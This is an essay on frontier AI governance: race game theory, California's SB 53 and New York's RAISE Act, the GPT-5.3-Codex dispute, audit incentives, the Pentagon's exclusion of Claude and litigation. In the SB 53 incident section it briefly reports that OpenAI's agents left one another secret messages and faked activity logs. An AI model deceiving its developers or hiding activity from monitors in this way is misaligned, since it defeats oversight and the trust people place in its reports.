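In stage two, developers A and B each choose caution or speed, taking the law as given. Each cell lists the value of the outcome to A, then to B, counting both their profits and their fear of a catastrophe.

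| No binding law | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A goes fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is cautious, A gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being cautious. A therefore goes fast whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 3 when both would have got 6 by being cautious. A can then truthfully say that caution would only have handed the lead to B.

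Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 4 on any developer that goes fast. If A goes fast, it then gets only 4 when B is cautious and −1 when B also goes fast, so A does better by being cautious in both cases. The same is true for B. Both developers are therefore cautious and get 6 each, which is 3 more than they would get without the law, even though it restricts them.

Stage one comes earlier, while legislators are deciding whether to pass the law. Suppose the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, and A can raise this to 50 percent by supporting it. Support would then be worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to A, twice the 0.3 it would lose through lobbying and lost goodwill. Now suppose A stays silent, the law fails, and A goes fast. Its excuse is still true in stage two, but it is incomplete, because A passed up a worthwhile chance to change the situation it now blames. If A worked against the law, it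 helped to create that situation.

The excuse is complete if A supported the law and lost, and there are other conditions under which A could fairly have done less:

- **Support might achieve little.** If it raised the law's chances by only 5 points, it would be worth 0.15 to A, less than the cost of 0.3.
- **The law might not bind B.** If B works in a country that the law can't reach, A would be cautious alone and get 1 instead of 3. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is of this kind, and it is a reason to want an international agreement as well as a national law.
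- **The law might be badly designed.** A rule that costs A a lot and does little for safety isn't worth the 3 points in the example.

The first condition is harder for Anthropic to use than for an ordinary company, because Anthropic says its policy weighs costs and benefits to the world at large. If the law were worth 50 to the public, a campaign that raised its chances by one percentage point would be worth 0.5, more than the 0.3 it costs A.

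Outsiders can also use the game to assess what developers say about competition. A developer that blames competition for its speed is claiming that its interests resemble those in the table, so it should welcome a law that binds its rivals equally. If it opposes such a law, and none of these conditions applies, it more likely expects to win the race and prefers to continue.

### GovAI's criticism and Karnofsky's defence

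Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, made the stage-one objection to Anthropic in early 2026. They argued that if Anthropic faces a collective action problem that only strong regulation can solve, then by its own reasoning it should advocate stronger rules. They thought it was taking some steps in that direction but fewer than its reasoning implied, though they accepted that the political climate was difficult. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, for example by committing to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

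Karnofsky's defence is mostly about what advocacy can achieve. He had hoped that safety frameworks would help build a consensus for regulation strong enough to keep risks low, and says he is disappointed by how little interest there has been. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry, so they are much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. He therefore argues that a developer can do more for future laws by showing that a safeguard is practical than by promising an ideal one. He also warns that overreaching can cause a backlash.

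The history of SB 53 supports his first point, since California largely wrote existing company practice into law. It also shows the weakness of the strategy, because if laws follow practice and competition holds practice down, the laws will stop at about the level that competition allows. To avoid this, developers would need to argue for rules that go beyond what any of them does today, but in 2024 Anthropic asked California to make SB 1047 less prescriptive.

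The old policy partly addressed this problem. Under the 2024 exception, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would also press the US government to act. The current policy has a weaker requirement. When Anthropic relies on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its risk report must describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, but it could meet this requirement by describing very little. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses include no similar requirement.

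Since then Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In September 2026 its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. In his November essay he proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that OpenAI was also asking for a slower race.

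In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf doubts that the companies should have this role. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A general slowdown could protect a leader's position, as Stigler might have predicted. Karnofsky thinks a proposal to slow down is most believable when it comes from the company that is ahead. Both can be right, which is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the terms of a slowdown.

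Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes, citing Reuters. Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long as the one it says the public needs, and this gap is one part of the difference between what it does alone and what it would have everyone do. How hard the company pushes for the longer wait will become clear when Congress has a bill that includes a waiting period.

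## Laws that hold a developer to a plan it wrote itself

A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make such promises harder to break but let the company decide most of what it promises. Both laws are examples of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan but does not prescribe the safeguards.

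### When a regulator should let the firm write the plan

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an early version of this approach in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each company would write safety rules for its own operations. A public agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak, and breaking an approved rule would be an offence. The company would also run a compliance group, whose head would have to tell the agency whenever managers overruled the group. Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each business better than general ones and to change faster. He knew that companies would try to write rules that suited themselves, and he relied on the agency's approval to stop them.

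California adopted the penalties but not the approval requirement, so a developer's framework takes effect without any official agreeing that it is good enough. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require a compliance officer to tell the state when they are overruled.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that whether this kind of law makes sense depends on how much the regulated firms differ and on whether the government can measure results.

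| | Firms are much alike | Firms differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can measure results** | Set a limit or prescribe a technology | Set a limit and let each firm choose how to meet it |
| **Government can't measure results** | Prescribe a technology | Require each firm to plan |

Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right cell because developers train and sell their models in different ways, and nobody can measure how well a company has prevented a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

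A regulator that holds a firm to its own plan has to check whether the firm followed the plan and whether the plan is any good. American meat plants, for example, must write a plan that identifies the points where contamination could enter and sets a limit for each one, such as a maximum temperature, and they must keep records. An inspector can read the temperature log to see whether the plant followed its plan. It is harder to tell whether the plan is any good, but the government can also test the meat for salmonella. An AI regulator can read a developer's records if the law gives it access, but it has no equivalent of the salmonella test. It therefore needs people who can judge a plan on its merits, especially where the case for letting firms write their own plans is strongest.

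### How SB 53 works, from coverage to penalty

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or have begun a training run meant to exceed that threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only a "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million, must write a framework.

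The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from models the company uses internally. That verb is vague enough that a company could write that it will hire outside evaluators when it considers them useful, then hire none without breaking a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law does not stop a company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. No major developer has gone that far, although Stelling, Papadatos and colleagues gave the median framework a score of only 18 percent.

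A company can change its framework without anyone having to approve the justification it publishes. It has 30 days from the change to publish, so the text seems to let a company relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new rule up to four weeks later.

Developers must report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers usually have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

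Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident apply only if someone has already been hurt or a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This could matter for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception of the developer, but state officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The act doesn't define how large an increase in risk must be to count as material. The developer must judge this first, because the state may not learn of an internal incident unless someone reports it.

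The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but cannot be fined under that clause for ignoring them.

| Part of SB 53 | What the state fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limits on compute and revenue | How it trains, and so how much compute it uses |
| Framework | Ten subjects | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
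| Changes | Yearly review; 30 days to publish | What to change, and at first whether the change is material |
| Reports on new models | The list of contents and the release-day deadline | The assessment and how much detail to summarise |
| Internal use | A duty to send summaries | The assessment, and the schedule if it is reasonable |
| Incidents | Four categories and the deadlines | At first, whether an event qualifies |
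| Penalty | The maximum, and who can sue | How easy its own plan is to follow |

SB 53 also gives the state no routine way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General's office has been trying to get better at spotting possible violations itself. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta said that it was adding in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

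New York's RAISE Act uses the same language for the framework as California's SB 53, so the developer writes the same parts of it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the laws differ in supervision. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement every two years, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The most important difference may be that New York's new oversight office can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements. New York can therefore demand more disclosure without passing another law, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. Neither state has given an agency a clear power to tell a developer that its safeguards are too weak.

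### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking. The watchdog group the Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

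The framework called for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. The company said the safeguards applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

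| | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Midas Project's reading:** High cyber capability is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| **OpenAI's reading:** both are needed | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

The readings give different answers only if the model lacks long-range autonomy, and OpenAI also judged whether it did. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' opinion, while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

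OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from its uncertainty about autonomy. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI explains that it treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. On autonomy, it took the absence of strong evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards off. The report's introduction describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI concedes on page 29 of the report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

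OpenAI changed what its rule required without editing the framework. It read a second condition into the rule, and its finding that the model did not meet that condition depended on which tests it chose. Any law that holds a developer to its own plan gives the developer this power, because someone has to apply the plan's general wording to a particular model before release, and only the developer is in a position to do so.

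In OpenAI's defense, it wrote the framework as guidance for its own staff before SB 53 was law, and such documents are often loosely worded. It also disclosed its reading of the framework when it released the model, without waiting for a complaint. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

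Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. That principle would favour the Midas Project's reading, but no court has decided whether it applies to a safety framework. A judge might also ask whether OpenAI's clarification was a material change, which the company would have had to publish as a modified framework with a justification. SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but only to its ban on misleading statements, so the exception would not protect a company that had failed to follow its framework.

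By early December 2026, California had announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Its September subpoena to OpenAI concerned Hugging Face, although the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The claims described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) rest on the general law of unfair competition and public nuisance, and the suit seeks $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition statute.

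### One document for the state and another for the public

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said this framework would meet its legal duty, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice, even where that differed from or went beyond the law.

Keeping the two apart has an obvious advantage for a company that wants to set ambitious goals. If it put a goal in the legal document and missed it, the state could sue. A company would add a promise to its binding plan only if

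*value of being bound > chance of missing the promise × cost of a violation.*

If there is a 10 percent chance of failing to keep a promise and the fine is the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The full expected loss is higher because a violation would also bring an investigation and produce evidence that other plaintiffs could use. But SB 53 gives a developer little reason to put ambitious promises in its plan. It gives no credit for promising more than the ten subjects require, so even a small legal risk is a reason to make those promises somewhere else.

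The separation therefore has mixed effects. Without it, Anthropic might have deleted some of its goals to avoid being held to them, leaving the public without a standard by which to judge the company. But it also means that the promises the state can most easily enforce tend to be the ones the company is surest of keeping. Companies can still improve their reputations by promising more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. It also urges the company to restore its promise to pause.

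A voluntary policy is still subject to some laws. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Kumayama and colleagues add that California's false advertising law may apply to published frameworks. These laws could be used against a company that falsely claims to use a safeguard, but not against one that openly lowers its goals.

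When a developer has two documents, it can also be unclear which promise applies. In its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: hacking, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Nolan and Forlini. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to the group has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

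In February the two sides had argued over what OpenAI's words meant, but by September they were arguing over the purpose of the legal document. A missing tier may not matter much if the document only describes how other policies satisfy the law, but each missing tier could be a violation if the document is the plan that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. The case also shows that a legal document can promise more than a voluntary framework, since only the legal document included tiers for loss of control.

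California could reduce developers' incentive to promise little by setting minimum requirements for what a framework contains. Ziosi and colleagues say the level of detail is one of the choices the state still has to make as it implements the law.

### German banks that estimated their own risk

Banking provides a measured example of what firms do when their own estimates determine how strictly a rule binds them. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks would rather hold less of it. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, the requirement was

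*capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan.*

A bank could use risk weights from a standard table or, if the supervisor approved, calculate them from its own model of how likely the borrower was to default. On a €100 million loan with a standard weight of 100 percent, the bank needed €8 million of capital. If its own model lowered the weight to 60 percent, the bank needed €4.8 million.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change using German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for some years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others still under the old system. The researchers could compare the two groups within one bank, which rules out the explanation that the banks choosing models were riskier.

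Loans under the banks' own models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. In a 2016 version of the study, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. A bank that expected 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers would have seen 15 to 20. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk missing from the models. Banks with more to gain understated the risk more. Large banks, which could afford to build models, expanded their lending by taking business from small ones.

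A developer's capability assessment resembles a bank's risk model in that the developer benefits from a low result, which means fewer safeguards and an earlier release. But the comparison is flawed in several ways. Loans default every year, so researchers could check the banks' forecasts against thousands of outcomes. Catastrophes from AI are too rare for such a check, so a biased assessment could go unnoticed for much longer. German supervisors also had to approve each bank's model before the bank could use it, and the estimates were still too low, whereas California doesn't approve developers' assessments at all.

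But a bank's estimate fed directly into a formula, so a slightly lower number saved money at once, while a developer's assessment has a less automatic effect. Banks also kept their models confidential, while developers publish much of their reasoning, which is how the Midas Project could challenge OpenAI. And OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could have pointed to the lack of definitive evidence, which is the opposite of what the German banks did. The study is good evidence that self-assessment can go wrong even under supervision, but we can't infer from it how far AI developers understate their risks.

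### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An independent audit would give a regulator a check on a developer's own account. Illinois is the first state to require one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with the state's rules on frameworks.

The auditor will see more than the public does. The developer must provide all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied and, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, makes recommendations. The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days. A developer that breaks the law could owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later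 ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares. But an auditor would still want to be hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for four more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points would cost the auditor an expected $2 million (0.25 × $8 million), a full year's fee.

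A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this incentive can ruin an audit system, and that changing it helps (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did.

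The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

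Illinois could copy much of this design by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from an approved list. Rechecking the audits would be harder, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas a second inspector can measure the particles from a chimney again. Few people are qualified to settle such a disagreement, and those who are also move between the institutions involved. Since working on the California study by Ziosi and colleagues, one of its authors has joined the state office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. An assigned auditor may still hope to work for the developer later.

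The Illinois audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. An auditor applying that test to GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whether High cyber capability was enough to require the extra safeguards, and OpenAI, the auditor's client, would already have given its own answer. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers by having licensed verifiers judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

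## Rules that developers did not write

In 2026 the Pentagon, the courts and local electorates all pressured frontier developers through rules the companies had not drafted. A developer can write its own safety plan and pick its own auditor, but it has no say in which judge hears a lawsuit against it or who votes in a county where it wants to build. How well such rules constrain developers depends partly on how many people are paying attention.

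### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how several European countries and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it and deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers had a harder time getting the rules they wanted on executive pay, which made ordinary people angry.

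Culpepper calls the difference salience, meaning how much voters care about an issue compared with others. Voters care very little about the wording of a European technical standard, but they came to care a good deal about the moratorium on state AI laws before the Senate rejected it. Salience can fade, so a company that loses while voters are paying attention can try again once they lose interest. High salience also weakens business influence without guaranteeing a sensible rule, because voters may be angry about something other than safety.

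### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude under a contract policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

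On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

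The government had a serious argument, since elected officials, not suppliers, are accountable for how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, and no commander would want to wait for that call. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

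The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two safeguards. They were fairly weak, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. But without them, the law is the only limit left, and Anthropic complained that the law has gaps. Congress could close those gaps for every supplier at once. That would protect the public better than one company's contract, which the Pentagon can avoid by buying from a competitor.

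### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and only the appeals court in Washington can review decisions under the newer one. The courts reached opposite results. The Washington column draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
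|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
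| Result | Anthropic won against the designation, the order to agencies and the ban on contractors | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 provision, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin struck down the wider ban on contractors using Claude. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor that makes boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

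The courts also considered Anthropic's control over a model at different stages. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The majority in Washington replied that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. This reduces the risk, but nobody can test for everything.

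The majority's reading gives the Pentagon considerable influence over other developers' policies. Under that reading, good intentions are no defence, because the test is whether a company can restrict how its product works. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade associations TechNet and CCIA, which usually argue against AI regulation, filed a joint brief with two others supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting the company, in their personal capacities.

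### How Anthropic could still get the label removed

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result.

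Litigation has been quick by the standards of American courts but slow for an AI company. The judges in the Washington case agreed to hurry, but it still took 200 days from filing to ruling, and they refused to suspend the exclusion in the meantime. In late March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, which limited the damage. Anthropic estimated, without rebuttal, that if those measures returned, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The surviving exclusion is narrower and should cost less. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal against Lin's ruling as well.

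A settlement could be much faster. Anthropic could accept "all lawful uses", give up the two restrictions it has fought to keep, and ask the Pentagon to withdraw the label. A compromise may also be possible, since Michael emailed the company on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic did settle another dispute with the government, over export controls on its models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls in late June, after Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic's Tom Brown had worked on a solution, according to 杨 in *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧，五角大楼：仍将其列为供应链风险*. On 2 September Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side", according to Curi (2026) in *Lutnick*. Michael replied the next day that the Pentagon's supply chain risk label still applied.

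The contrast partly fits Culpepper's account. The Commerce dispute was over a technical problem that officials and engineers could solve together: how to stop people from tricking the models into helping with cyberattacks. The Pentagon dispute became a public test of who commands the military, and retreating would have embarrassed both sides. But the Pentagon also wanted something Anthropic was unwilling to give, so the negotiations might have failed in private too.

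### Laws that apply to everybody

A developer can lose a lawsuit without breaking any AI statute. In a negligence case, someone who has suffered harm must show that the company owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide what counts as careless. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the harm.*

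If a $2 million test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million disaster, it would prevent an expected $5 million in harm, and a developer that skips it is careless. Courts seldom have such exact numbers, especially for AI, but they also weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent.

In negligence cases, industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices. A developer can therefore be found negligent even if it does what its competitors do. This gives developers less influence over negligence law than over the parts of SB 53 that refer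 to industry consensus.

Under product liability law, even a careful company can be liable if it sells a product with a dangerous defect or without a necessary warning. For design defects, many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, which brings the test closer to negligence. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

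Consumer protection law lets a state sue over misleading claims before any injured customer does. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says its protections for younger users lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states.

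California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its own suit over OpenAI's cybersecurity. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, and the penalty would be $2.5 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million users. Judges have wide discretion over how to count violations.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity as evidence. Developers have also used such warnings to argue for regulation.

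The suit is unlikely to succeed. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent resources responding to the practice it objects to, so the nonprofits may qualify. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt a national industry under a broadly worded statute, and most judges would probably regard that as a decision for legislators. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five competitors at once, which no developer's voluntary pause can do.

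### Settlements and liability shields

Developers did not write the law of negligence, but they can influence how it affects them. Their terms of service can limit what users may claim or send disputes to private arbitration. These terms don't bind a state attorney general or a stranger harmed by someone else's use of a model.

A company can also settle with the states, which lets it help write the terms. The largest precedent is the tobacco settlement. Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in May 1994, and in November 1998 the main manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. The agreement also encouraged states to pass laws requiring manufacturers that had not signed to set money aside for future claims, which protected the signatories from cheaper competitors. A settlement over chatbots could likewise make the protections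 OpenAI already offers the standard for all developers.

The most complete way for a company to escape liability is a liability shield, a statute that blocks the lawsuits. American cities began suing gun manufacturers in 1998, and in 2005 Congress barred most such suits, including those already before the courts. Bills like the one OpenAI endorsed in Illinois would give AI developers narrower protection. A shield costs a company little compared with a large judgment, but it requires a legislature to side openly with the company against people it may have hurt. By Culpepper's argument, a shield should be hardest to get just after a disaster, when the company needs it most.

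### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. It also reported that opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

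Culpepper would expect these results on an issue that people notice on their utility bills. They probably overstate national hostility, because opponents tend to force a vote where they think they can win. They are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety. A town that turns away a data centre may slightly slow the growth of computing power, but it does not make developers test their models.

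A developer can respond by building elsewhere. The country has more than 3,000 counties, so 41 measures leave plenty of land, although far fewer places have enough electricity. The main drawback is delay. If a data centre would earn $100 million a month in profit and the move delays it by nine months, the developer forgoes $900 million before paying anything extra for the new site. Developers that rent computing power from other companies are affected indirectly, through higher prices or a longer wait.

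The industry can also ask a state to overrule its towns, since local governments in the United States have only the powers their states allow them. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas in November 2014. In May 2015 the state passed a law that took such decisions away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban the next month. The industry may find it harder to get a similar law for data centres if legislators' own constituents also blame the centres for rising bills.

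### Slow to move or impossible to move

None of these constraints is permanent, but a developer may have to treat one as fixed when it makes a particular decision. That is the case whenever

*time needed to change the rule > time left before the decision.*

A company that must sign a military contract next month can't wait for an appeal, but one planning its products for 2030 can reasonably hope for a new defense secretary or an amended statute. The table shows how long each route has taken in this case or in the closest precedent.

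| Constraint | Way out | What it costs | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon exclusion | Accept "all lawful uses" | The two remaining restrictions | Perhaps days |
| | Rehearing, then the Supreme Court | Legal fees and lost military business | Months to years, after 200 days for the first ruling |
| State suits against OpenAI | Settlement | Payments and promises that a court can enforce | Four and a half years for tobacco |
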